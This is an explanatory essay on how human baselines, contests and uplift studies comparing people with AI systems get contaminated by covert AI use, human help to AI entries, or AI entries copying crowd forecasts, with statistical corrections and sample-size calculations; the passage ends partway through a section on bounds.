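# Keeping Human Baselines and AI Entries Separate in Comparisons of Human and AI Capability

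## What a human–AI comparison measures and how it becomes contaminated

A human–AI comparison compares how well people and an AI system perform a task, or how well people perform it with and without AI. Researchers use these comparisons because a raw test score is hard to interpret alone. If a model answers 71% of a set of tax questions correctly, most readers cannot judge how good that is until they learn that practising accountants answer 60% correctly. Claims that a system is "super-human", that it matches the best human forecasters, or that it lets a beginner do a specialist's work all depend on such comparisons.

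Human–AI comparisons also require that the people who stand for unaided human ability work without AI, and that the AI system work without people. Both requirements have become hard to guarantee, because participants can use chatbots on their phones and teams that submit AI systems to contests have a motive to help them win. *Contamination* is help that passes from one side of a comparison to the other in violation of its stated conditions. It can make an AI system look better or worse than it is, depending mostly on which side received the help.

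### The three designs

Researchers seldom test a model on its own. A *model* is the trained network itself, such as GPT-4, which takes in text and produces text. Researchers usually run it with a *scaffold*, software that gives the model tools, repeats its attempts and chooses or formats its answers. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the scaffold of a forecasting system as a program that "handholds" the model through a long research process. The model, scaffold and settings together make up the *AI entry*, and the score applies to the whole entry. Because people write the scaffold, every entry includes human work. This is acceptable as long as they finished that work before anyone knew the task.

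The simplest design measures a *human baseline*, the performance of a defined group of people, and compares a model's score with it. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, timed people with relevant expertise on software tasks and ran models on the same tasks (Kwa, West et al., 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). A model's "50% time horizon" is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the later version of the method, which has 228 tasks. Software engineers typically make about four timed attempts at each task, and METR combines the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get a valid measurement, for instance because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's value instead. It reuses the same human times for one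 model after another, which makes them a *frozen baseline*.

In a contest, people and AI entries face the same problems, ideally at the same time and under an organiser who can watch both. The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad came close to this ideal. Students worked with pen and paper while AI companies ran unreleased models on the problems. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then announced unofficial gold medals for solving five of the six. Forecasting tournaments are also contests, in which entrants put probabilities on future events and organisers score the forecasts as the events resolve.

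An *uplift study* measures how much better people do with AI than without it. Researchers randomly assign participants from one pool to an AI arm or a *control arm*, which works without AI but often has ordinary internet access. People who choose to use AI differ from people who don't in skill, enthusiasm or free time. Random assignment tends to spread such differences over both arms, so a gap larger than chance would produce must come from the AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks they worked on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence, 77 of them with leading AI models and 76 with only the internet. Only 5.2% of the AI arm and 6.6% of the control arm completed the core sequence of tasks, and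 the difference was not significant.

That result is a good reason to keep the designs separate. Models had already outperformed experts on written biology tests, but access to them did not measurably help novices finish the laboratory work. However, so few people finished in either arm that the trial could have missed a moderate effect. A model's lead over a human baseline is therefore poor evidence of uplift.

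Control arms and human baselines are easy to confuse because both usually consist of people without AI. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 experts with experience running uplift studies, distinguishes them by use. A control arm identifies the effect of AI within one study, while a baseline is a reference point for comparing results across studies or over time.

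### Three routes of contamination

**Covert AI use.** Suppose a test developer pays 20 accountants to answer the tax questions without AI. Unaided, they would average 60%. If five of them paste the questions into a chatbot and score 90%, the published human baseline rises to 67.5%, and the model's score of 71% looks close to the human average instead of 11 points above it.

Participants can contaminate a study without meaning any harm. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a range of AI use, from translating the instructions to having an AI agent operate the browser and complete the whole study. Uplift studies are exposed in a way that most medical trials aren't. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that control patients in a drug trial probably can't get the drug, whereas a control group with internet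 access can reach a chatbot in seconds. Paskov and colleagues reserve "contamination" for control participants who use AI directly, and use "spillover" for subtler cases, such as a control participant who picks up a strategy from a friend in the AI arm. The wider sense of contamination covers both, since both bring AI help into the control group.

**Human help.** If a person helps an AI system during a test, the result no longer measures what the system can do alone. Suppose a company enters its system in a programming contest. The system misreads the input format of one problem, an engineer watching the log adds a line to the prompt, and the next attempt passes. The scoreboard lists the problem as solved, just like any other. A milder form of help is when the engineer looks over two finished programs and submits the better one.

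Outsiders usually cannot tell whether humans helped an AI entry. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* quotes the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, who said after the 2025 contest that the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including "whether there was any human involvement". The organisers could therefore vouch for the conditions under which the human contestants worked, but not for those of the AI systems, though this is no evidence that anyone helped the systems.

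**Human answers as input.** A forecasting tournament includes a question on whether a new bridge will open by June. The combined forecast of 300 people on a public website is 80%. An AI entry finds this forecast with its search tool and submits 79%. It will score about as well as the crowd, even if it could not have forecast the opening on its own.

This route is easy to overlook because nobody in the example cheated or touched the system. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call it "piggybacking on human forecasts" and argue that it makes a claim of matching human performance circular, because the model may simply be copying the humans. There is good evidence that models do copy. Entries on the tournament leaderboard of ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, receive the current market forecast with each market question, according to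 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*. The institute, which runs the benchmark, found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's predictions and the market forecasts in its prompts. (Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the matter, reproduces the finding in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*.) Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an analysis posted on a forum, compared runs of ForecastBench's own models with and without the market forecast. They scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, on a scale where a constant answer of 50% earns 50. Submitting the market forecast unchanged would have earned 70.93.

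Strictly, though, the ForecastBench case breaks no rules. Entrants are openly allowed to use the market price, and the human forecasters saw it too. A score under those rules fairly measures what an entrant adds to the market's forecast, and Paleka and colleagues recommend that benchmarks measure an entry's edge over the crowd. But it is misleading to cite the score as proof that a system can forecast on its own.

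### Which way the error runs

Contamination has a usual direction for each route, and the direction flips if the "help" does harm.

| What crosses over | Usual error | Error if the help does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Covert AI use in a human baseline or contest | Human score too high; the AI entry's lead too small | Human score too low; the AI entry's lead too large |
| Covert AI use in a control arm | Measured uplift too small | Measured harm from AI too small |
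| Human help to an AI entry | AI score too high; the system seems more autonomous than it is | AI score too low, after a wrong hint or a bad choice of output |
| Human answers as input to an AI entry | AI score pulled up towards the crowd's; independent skill overstated | AI score pulled down towards the crowd's, if the AI alone would have done better |

A METR trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), illustrates why the last column matters. It followed 16 programmers through 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR randomised the tasks instead of the people, allowing AI on some and forbidding it on the rest, and the tasks took 19% longer with AI. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, and the programmers had secretly used AI on a quarter of the forbidden tasks, the average time for those tasks would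 have risen to about 105 minutes and the measured slowdown would have shrunk to about 14%. Covert AI use in a control arm therefore shrinks the measured effect, whether AI speeds work up or slows it down. It can even reverse the effect if the control participants' own chatbot is better than the one under study.

To tell which way contamination has biased a result, a researcher must therefore know whether AI helps with the task, and intuition is a bad guide to that. The programmers in the trial had expected AI to save them 24% of their time. The direction of the effect can also change. METR (2026) later estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for programmers who returned from the first trial and 4% less for new recruits, with intervals that include zero in both cases. METR treats these figures as weak evidence, since many programmers stayed out of the study or withheld tasks because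 they did not want to work without AI. This selection effect can distort a study even when there is no contamination.

### Why the direction matters

Human baselines now matter a good deal in arguments about how fast AI is advancing. Nguyen and Fithian recount how METR's plot of time horizons helped start advocacy for slowing AI development by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Senator Bernie Sanders and others. The plot's vertical axis is human working time. If the engineers who supplied those times had covertly used AI and finished sooner, the horizons would be too short and the models would look weaker than they are. If AI had shortened the times for all tasks by the same proportion, the measured growth rate would not change (Kwa and colleagues put the doubling time at about seven months). If it had shortened only the times for the longest tasks, the recent end of the curve would be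 flatter, and any forecast extrapolated from it would underestimate future progress.

Uplift studies inform decisions about risk thresholds, the capability levels at which a company or government has said it will require more safeguards. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts, seven aimed at least in part to evaluate worst-case misuse. In a misuse study, a contaminated control arm is dangerous because it usually makes a model that helps would-be attackers look harmless. Human help to an AI entry tends to cause the opposite error, making the system seem more autonomous than it is. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that many thresholds do not specify whether the people in the human baseline have AI assistance, which leaves those thresholds ambiguous even before a study begins.

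### Test-data leakage and ordinary unfairness

In machine learning, "contamination" usually means something else, called *test-data leakage* here. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional form, in which test questions leak into a model's training data, and adds a newer one, in which a model's search tool finds a page containing the question and its answer. Either kind would spoil a model's score even if no human had taken the test. Test-data leakage reveals the answer key, whereas a crowd's forecast comes from the human side of the comparison and may well be wrong.

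The remedies also differ. Fresh questions prevent leakage. For example, the answer to a question about next year can't leak, because it doesn't exist yet, but the model can still copy the crowd's forecast. Some cases involve both problems, such as when an AI entry's search tool finds a solution that a human contestant posted during the contest.

Ordinary unfairness is more common than either. It arises when people and models work under unequal conditions, such as different time limits or tools, but neither side helps the other. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines and found the methods neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure differences between people and models robustly. Many studies used too few people, or in effect gave people and models different tasks. Reports often don't state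 the conditions at all. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one stated a time limit for the people.

Whether a practice makes a comparison unfair or contaminates it can depend on who carries it out. In the Scientific American article, the mathematician Emily Riehl objected that AI systems entered in the Olympiad often generate several solutions and submit the strongest, as if several students had worked separately and handed in only the best paper. If the scaffold chooses the solution, the contest is uneven but the entry is still the machine's own work, whereas a choice made by an employee contaminates the entry with human help.

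A frozen baseline can also be unfair without being contaminated. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared current systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate prediction, whose forecasts the institute had last collected in 2024. The institute listed the baseline's age as a caveat and announced a new round of human forecasts for the autumn. That round will address the baseline's age, but it will not determine how much of an AI entry's forecast came from the market price.

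## Deciding what help each side may use

Contamination is a breach of stated conditions, so evaluators must first state those conditions, and the right ones depend on the question they want to answer. An employer deciding whether to hand tax returns to an AI system needs to know how it compares with accountants as they work today, including any use of chatbots. An economist tracing AI progress since 2020 would rather use accountants who have no AI, because their performance should change less from year to year. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends that evaluators settle why they are testing before they choose anything else. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union.

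### Four conditions for the human side

Four conditions cover most studies. The table applies them to the accountants from the earlier example, whose average scores are invented, and to a model that answers 71% of the tax questions on its own.

| What the accountants may use | Their average | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 45% | Does the model beat what accountants can do from memory? |
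| Internet without AI | 60% | Does the model beat what accountants can do without any AI? |
| Ordinary present-day tools, including AI | 74% | Would the model alone beat accountants at their desks today? |
| Best available AI | 85% | Would the model alone beat accountants who have the strongest AI help? |

The model does better than accountants working without AI but worse than those who use it. Saying it "outperforms accountants" would be true in a sense, but it would mislead any employer whose accountants already use a chatbot.

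A no-tools condition suits contests such as the Mathematical Olympiad, where working from memory is part of the challenge. It is a poor guide to professional work, because professionals such as accountants look things up all the time. It is also not obviously fair, because a model without a search tool still retains a great deal of tax law from its training data.

Internet access without AI is a common choice for a control arm. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes uplift as an improvement on a "status quo", and gives an internet search as an example. But for many people in 2026, searching without AI is no longer the status quo.

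If the researcher allows ordinary present-day tools, participants use whatever they would use at work, with whatever skill they have. The result describes real practice but goes out of date quickly, so the researcher has to record which products and versions participants used.

In the best-available condition, everyone gets the strongest public model and time to learn it. If that is also the model under test, the gap between people using the model and the model alone measures what people add, which is 14 points in the table. A negative gap would mean that the accountants were overruling good answers.

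The AI side also needs conditions on its tools, computing budget, number of attempts and what it may read, and these too depend on the comparison's purpose. Under the European Union's code of practice, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers must draw out a model's abilities in a way that matches both potential misusers' capabilities and the model's expected use. An evaluator worried about skilled attackers should therefore give the model the tools and extra training that such attackers could provide. A researcher comparing a model with accountants working from memory has no reason to give it a search engine. In every case, the protocol should specify how much human involvement it allows once the task is known, from none to a person approving each step.

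### Cases a protocol has to settle

A "no AI" rule is unclear when participants can use a browser. A workable test is whether an AI system is responding to the participant's task. This excludes AI search summaries but allows existing web pages, even those written by AI. The test won't settle every case, but participants can apply it without asking the researchers.

**AI summaries in search results.** A control participant who uses a search engine may get a language model's answer above the links. This contaminates a no-AI condition, even though the participant has done nothing wrong. Researchers can supply a browser that blocks the summaries, and should check throughout the study that it still works, because search engines change without notice. If they can't block the summaries, they should rename the condition "internet search with AI summaries" and not claim that participants worked without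 AI.

**Code completion.** A single code editor can list the function names in a project, suggest the next line and write a whole program on request. Listing names doesn't require a language model, and programmers relied on it long before chatbots. A rule that names products will fail because the same product does all three. The protocol should forbid any feature in which a language model writes code, and researchers should switch those features off themselves.

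Machine translation is AI by most definitions, but banning it can make a programming test also a test of English. The cleanest solution is to give participants checked translations of the instructions beforehand. Otherwise, researchers can allow a dedicated translation tool for reading but forbid chatbots, which may solve the problem while translating it. If the task is itself to write or translate, the tool would do part of it, so a no-AI condition should exclude the tool.

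**AI-written web pages.** Participants can't reliably tell whether AI wrote a page, so researchers can't enforce a rule against reading AI-written pages. For a baseline of people using today's internet, researchers can reasonably allow pages that existed before the study and forbid sites that generate answers on request. If the study is meant to recreate conditions before generative AI, they could restrict participants to archived pages from before a cut-off date, but that would also exclude every later paper and manual written by people, and make the control arm look weaker than it should.

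**AI use outside study hours.** In a single-session study, researchers can prevent participants from asking AI about the task beforehand by keeping it secret until the session begins. In a study that lasts weeks, participants might ask a chatbot about the task at home, or use one for something unrelated, such as writing a birthday invitation. Banning all AI use for that long would drive away some volunteers and tempt others to lie. A ban only on discussing the task or its subject with an AI system is easier to follow. No rule can remove the habits and knowledge that participants acquired from AI before they enrolled.

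### What the safety frameworks compare with

AI companies publish their risk thresholds in policies called *frontier safety frameworks*. Several thresholds concern uplift, and the companies measure it from different starting points.

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) counts the additional harm from misuse "relative to a baseline without generative AI". These baselines differ slightly because the tools available in 2021 included some generative AI. OpenAI was already selling access to its language model GPT-3, and GitHub was previewing an AI code-completion tool.

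Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a more recent point of comparison. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic asks whether a well-resourced team could use a model to do what would otherwise require recruiting a world-leading specialist. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world with "access only to the best AI models as of 2023", which include GPT-4. For weapons that are not novel, the threshold is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, with no point of comparison specified.

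The baseline varies even within one company. OpenAI sets its High threshold for AI self-improvement at an effect like giving each of its researchers a capable assistant engineer, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline". Chatbots were in wide use by 2024, so this baseline is in effect people with the AI available that year. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) rates the company's new models High for biology and chemistry and for cybersecurity, but not for self-improvement. These ratings aren't on a common scale, because the thresholds require different abilities and use baselines from different years.

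OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds have no human baseline. One way a model with tools can reach the "Critical" level is by finding and developing serious exploits in many well-protected systems "without human intervention", so a hint from an engineer would invalidate the evidence for that threshold. For the biology threshold, by contrast, the evaluator wants to measure what a person can do with the model. OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. The threshold's wording may soon change, since the company had said about two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise the framework.

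In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the middle tier for loss of control includes a model whose impact is "broadly equivalent to an expert human executing complex, sustained tasks". This wording doesn't specify whether the expert may use AI. The threshold stays roughly fixed if the expert works without it, but if the expert may use the latest models, the threshold rises with every release, and a model could improve for years without reaching it.

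European law is even less specific. The EU's AI Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so it compares AI systems with each other. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary route to complying with the Act, lists "human uplift studies" among its examples of model evaluation, but its glossary defines neither "uplift" nor "baseline". The Code does require companies to set measurable risk tiers and to justify how they use them. An uplift tier is hard to call measurable if it doesn't state what is being compared, so regulators would have grounds to ask companies to state the comparison.

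### How the comparison decides the result

Suppose that 30% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with a new model's help, and that a company counts a gain of 15 percentage points as "meaningful". These figures are invented.

| What novices have without the new model | Success without it | Gain from it | Threshold met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet, no generative AI | 10% | 20 points | Yes |
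| Best AI models of 2023 | 18% | 12 points | No |
| Best AI models already public | 27% | 3 points | No |

The model and the novices' success with it are the same in every row, so a company that waited for the results before choosing a comparison could pick the one that gave the verdict it wanted.

Comparing a new model with the latest public models can also miss a large gain that builds up over several releases. Suppose five releases in a row each raise novices' success rate by 6 points, taking it from 10% to 40%. No release comes near the 15-point threshold when compared with its predecessor. Measured against the original 10%, the third release, at 28%, crosses it.

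The choice also changes how large a study has to be. A trial needs about 60 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a rise from 27% to 30%, it needs about 3,500 in each arm. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues had fewer than 80 in each. A trial of that size that gave its control arm current AI would very probably find no significant uplift, and that result would be weak evidence about risk.

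### Should the baseline have AI?

Those who favour unaided baselines want a fixed standard of comparison. If the people in the baseline use AI, their score rises with each new product, and a model that improves at the same rate appears not to improve. If participants copy answers from the model under test, researchers will find that the model matches humans when they have only compared it with itself. An unaided baseline also lets researchers measure all the risk that AI adds, including what earlier models have already added.

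The argument for letting human participants use AI is that unaided experts no longer represent real work. Someone choosing between an accountant and an AI system won't require the accountant to work without a chatbot. Unaided experts are also getting harder to find, as METR learned when developers declined to work without AI, and those who agree may not be typical. People who have used AI for years may also be slower without it than they were in 2021, so even an unaided baseline may change over time. Reusing an old baseline prevents that, but it means comparing new systems with older human work, such as that of superforecasters in 2024. Allowing AI also avoids the problem of participants using it against the rules.

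Both camps appeal to *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds to what already exists, but they use different baselines. One camp compares the model with a world without generative AI. The other compares it with a world that includes every model now on the market, reasonably arguing that withholding a model does little good if attackers can download an equally capable one. The EU code similarly exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is publicly available for download.

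Google uses both comparisons, at separate steps. It sets its misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI. When a model reaches a threshold, Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and may then consider what other public models offer. Google reasons that if those models are similarly capable and poorly protected, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

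For safety thresholds, it seems right to put the fixed comparison first and the present-day one second. The fixed comparison shows that a danger has arrived, and the present-day one helps people decide what to do about it. The risk with the present-day comparison is that every company excuses its own release by pointing to the others. For claims about jobs or productivity, the AI-equipped baseline should usually come first, because the employer's real alternative is a worker with AI. A study with three arms (no AI, existing AI and the new model) can report both differences if it is large enough to detect the smaller one.

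### A clause for a coding baseline

Suppose researchers want to know how long experienced programmers take over a set of software tasks without generative AI, and plan to reuse the times for later models. They might write:

> This baseline measures programmers who have internet access but no generative AI, and we will not describe it as a measure of how programmers normally work today. Participants work on computers we supply. They may use search, documentation, existing software packages, and editor features that list names or flag errors without a language model. They may not use chatbots, coding agents, AI code completion, or any site that generates an answer on request. We block AI summaries in search results and test the block every morning. A participant who sees a summary closes the page and tells us. Participants may read any web page that existed before the study began, whether a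 person or an AI wrote it, unless it contains a solution to the task. We provide the instructions in each participant's preferred language, and participants may use the translation tool on our computers to read other pages, but not to write code. Between sessions, they may use AI for unrelated matters. Until their last session ends, they may not discuss the tasks, or the programming problems in them, with an AI system or another person. Each AI entry receives the same instructions, files and web access. Once its developers have seen a task, they may not change the prompt or scaffold, give hints, or choose among outputs. If we change any of these rules after the first session, we will report the change and analyse earlier and later sessions separately.

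## Calculating how far contamination moves a result

Some participants will break even a well-written rule, so researchers have to decide whether the result is still usable. That depends on how many people used AI covertly, how much it helped them, and which statistic the researchers report. Covert AI use by 2% of participants can make a ranking worthless while barely changing the median.

### Averages

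Let *h* be the participants' average score if none of them uses AI, *a* their average if all of them do, and *c* the share who use it covertly. If the covert users are typical of the group, then:

observed average = (1 − *c*) × *h* + *c* × *a* = *h* + *c*(*a* − *h*)

With the accountants' figures from earlier (60% unaided, 90% with a chatbot, a quarter of them cheating), this comes to 67.5%. The formula also gives the amount of covert use that would completely hide a model's lead. A model that scores *m* ties with the measured human score when *c* = (*m* − *h*)/(*a* − *h*). For the model that scored 71%, that is 11/30, or about 37% of the accountants. If it had scored 63%, 10% would have been enough, so a narrow human win is weak evidence that people are better.

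To recover the unaided average, researchers can rearrange the formula as *h* = (observed average − *c* × *a*)/(1 − *c*). This requires an estimate of *a*, which they could get by openly giving AI to a separate group. The calculation assumes that the covert users are typical participants. If they aren't, the baseline still rises by *c* times their own average gain from AI, but that gain may be very different from *a* − *h*.

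### Uplift studies

In an uplift study, people can depart from their assignment in both arms. The control arm averages *h* + *c*(*a* − *h*), as before. If a share *n* of the AI arm never uses the AI, that arm averages *a* − *n*(*a* − *h*). Subtracting one from the other gives:

observed difference = (1 − *c* − *n*) × true difference

Suppose 40% of people can complete a task without AI and 60% can with it. If a quarter of the control arm covertly uses AI, 45% of that arm succeeds and the measured uplift is 15 points instead of 20. If a tenth of the AI arm also ignores the AI, that arm's success rate falls to 58% and the measured uplift to 13 points. If the share of the control arm that uses AI and the share of the AI arm that ignores it add up to 100%, the measured uplift will be zero however much AI helps.

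The 15-point figure comes from an *intention-to-treat* analysis, which compares people by the arm they were assigned to, whether or not they used AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sensibly makes this the primary analysis, because the researchers randomised assignment and not use. But the figure describes the effect of being offered AI when a quarter of the people without the offer use it anyway. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) points out that such an effect may not carry over to a setting where people comply at a different rate. If a company wanted to know how much a model adds compared with no AI at all, and treated 18 points as the danger level, the 15-point figure would lead it to conclude wrongly that the model was below that level.

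The usual correction is to divide the observed difference in results by the difference in the share of each arm that used AI. Here 100% of the AI arm and 25% of the control arm used AI, so the observed difference of 15 points becomes a corrected uplift of 15/0.75 = 20 points. Statisticians call this the Wald estimate, or an instrumental-variable estimate, with random assignment as the instrument. *Accounting for No-Shows in Experimental Evaluation Designs* (Bloom, 1984) is an early treatment of the one-sided case, in which some people assigned to a programme never take part.

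Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, proved what the division estimates when people differ in how much they gain. Some participants would use AI in either arm, some would use it in neither, and the rest, the *compliers*, use it only when assigned to. Randomisation puts about the same share of each group in each arm. People who always or never use AI do equally well in both arms, so they cancel out in the subtraction. The whole difference therefore comes from the compliers, who make up 1 − *c* − *n* of each arm, and dividing by that share gives their average gain.

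The proof requires that assignment affects results only through AI use. That would fail if people in the control arm became discouraged on learning that they had to work without AI. The proof also requires that nobody would use AI when forbidden but decline it when offered. Imbens and Angrist show that if some people would, the observed difference can be zero or negative even when AI helps everyone. This second requirement is usually plausible, since few people would behave that way.

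Division adds no information, and it widens the confidence interval. With 100 people in each arm, the 95% interval around the 15-point difference runs from about 1 to 29 points before division and from about 2 to 38 after. The corrected figure also depends on the accuracy of the estimate of *c*. Researchers who caught only 10% of the control arm would report 16.7 points, and researchers who assumed 40% would report 25. Detectors miss some users and flag some non-users, so the share they flag must itself be corrected. It therefore seems right to report the corrected figure beside the intention-to-treat result and not in place of it, as the *Principles and Guidelines* also recommend.

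### When covert users are not typical

Researchers sometimes want to know the average gain for the whole group, not only for compliers. Suppose AI brings everyone to a 60% success rate, whatever their rate without it. The unaided rate for the whole group is again 40%, so the true average gain is 20 points in every row below.

| Who uses AI covertly | Their unaided success | Everyone else's unaided success | Measured success of the control arm | Measured uplift | Uplift after division |
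|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical quarter | 40% | 40% | 45% | 15 points | 20 points |
| The weakest quarter | 10% | 50% | 52.5% | 7.5 points | 10 points |
| The strongest quarter | 55% | 35% | 41.25% | 18.75 points | 25 points |

In all three cases, the division correctly gives the gain of the people who complied. But if the weakest participants are the ones who cheat, the estimate leaves out the people AI helps most. That is a serious omission in a study of whether novices could do something dangerous. It's unclear whether weaker or more skilled participants would cheat more. Struggling participants have the most reason to open a chatbot, but skilled ones may know better how to use it without getting caught.

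The correction can also fail because the two arms use different AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risks, lists AI in search results among the threats to a clean control arm, but it gives much less help than a leading chatbot. Suppose the model under study adds 20 points, and a quarter of the control arm read AI search summaries that add only 4. The measured uplift is 19 points, and a researcher who counted those people as full users would "correct" it to 25.3. If that quarter had instead secretly used a better model than the one under study, worth 30 points, the measured uplift would be 12.5 and the corrected one 16.7, which is still too low.

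A yes-or-no record of AI use is too crude for calculating how far contamination moves a result. The *Principles and Guidelines* recommend defining compliance in advance, for example as using the assigned tool on more than 80% of tasks, and tracking partial use continuously. Researchers who know which tools people used, and for how long, can at least test how much the result changes when light users are counted differently.

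### Sample size

Contamination makes a study less likely to detect an effect at all. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of participants, so a difference half as large needs four times as many people. Since contamination multiplies the difference by 1 − *c* − *n*, it multiplies the required sample by:

1/(1 − *c* − *n*)²

If a quarter of the control arm covertly uses AI, a trial needs 1/0.75², or about 1.8, times as many people. Without covert use, it needs about 97 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. Covert use raises the control arm's rate to 45%, and detecting the smaller difference takes about 173 people in each arm. A team that recruited only 97 per arm would have about a 55% chance of detecting the real 20-point uplift.

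Other fields have long adjusted their sample sizes for this. Penn State's statistics course page *Adjustment Factors for Sample Size Calculations* works through a drug trial in which 20% of the placebo group start an active treatment and 10% of the treatment group stop theirs. The trial then needs 409 people per group instead of 200. People who leave without providing a result require a separate adjustment, which raises the 200 to 236 if 15% will leave. A review, *Compliance in clinical trials*, reports that under certain assumptions the required sample doubles with 30% non-compliance and triples with 40%, which is close to the factors of 2.0 and 2.8 that the formula gives. The required sample grows quickly as contamination increases. In the World Bank's *Power Calculations 101*, which concerns programmes that few people join, a 10-point difference in take-up requires 100 times the sample.

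The formula assumes that non-compliance is unrelated to how much people gain. The World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited* considers the case where the people who take up a programme are those who benefit most from it. In its example, when take-up falls from 100% to 50%, the chance of detecting the effect drops from 99.7% to 64.7% if take-up is unrelated to benefit, but only to 90.4% if the half who take it up are exactly those who benefit most. Similarly, non-use in an AI arm lowers the chance of detecting an effect by less if the non-users would have gained little from AI.

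Sorting has the opposite effect in the control arm. If the people who gain most from AI are the ones who use it covertly, they shrink the measured difference by more than their share of the arm. In the weakest-quarter row of the table above, the measured uplift is 7.5 points instead of 20. Detecting the smaller uplift takes about seven times as many people, compared with 1.8 times if a random quarter had used AI.

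A larger sample also does not reduce the bias, as *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* points out for contamination that affects one arm more than the other. With a quarter of the control arm using AI, a trial of 10,000 people would measure an uplift very close to 15 points, with a narrow confidence interval that excludes the true uplift of 20 points.

### Ranks, medians and completion times

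Suppose 1,000 people enter a contest, and an AI entry scores higher than any of them would have scored unaided. Twenty of them secretly use a stronger AI and outscore the AI entry. The AI entry drops from 1st to 21st, although 98% of the people competed honestly.

The median hardly moves. It rises most if all twenty come from the bottom half and jump to the top, which makes it roughly the score that the 480th-best person, instead of the 500th, would have had unaided. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, that raises the median by less than one point. The mean also changes fairly little, since twenty people who each gain 40 points raise it by 0.8.

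*Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992) gives a general rule for such cases. If at most 2% of the scores are wrong, the true median lies between the 48th and 52nd percentiles of the observed scores, and other percentiles have the same margin of two on either side. If AI only ever raises scores, the true median lies between the observed 48th and 50th percentiles, which are about 0.75 points apart on the same bell curve. But the true score for entering the top 1% lies between the observed 97th and 99th percentiles, which are 6.7 points apart because scores thin out towards the top.

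Claims that an AI system beats the typical contestant therefore still hold if there is a little cheating, but claims about medals and first places may not. Cheating also introduces some error into honest entrants' Elo ratings, because those ratings depend on who beat whom.

Researchers often average completion times with the *geometric mean*, the *n*th root of the product of *n* values. It gives less weight to a few very slow attempts than the ordinary mean does. If a share *c* of people take a fraction *r* of their usual time, the geometric mean is multiplied by *r*^*c*. So if a fifth of the people in a baseline covertly use AI and finish in half their usual time, a 60-minute task appears to take 60 × 0.5^0.2, or about 52 minutes.

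How much an eight-minute error matters depends on how the times are used. If every task time in METR's collection were off by the same proportion, its time horizons would all be 13% too short. That is a fifth of a doubling, which would put the curve about six weeks behind at the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues estimated. The error matters more to someone using the same times to decide whether a model is faster than a programmer on one task.

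Covert use can also change whose times count, since METR leaves out failed attempts. A programmer who would have failed unaided may succeed slowly with a chatbot's help and raise the average. For hard tasks that few people complete, covert use could raise or lower the average overall.

### When the covert share is unknown

Researchers rarely know *c*, but they may be able to defend an upper limit for it. They can then report *bounds*, the lowest and highest true values that fit the data and the assumptions. In the trial where 45% of the control arm and 60% of the AI arm succeeded, suppose everyone in the AI arm used the AI, at most a quarter of the control arm did, and AI never turned a success into a failure.

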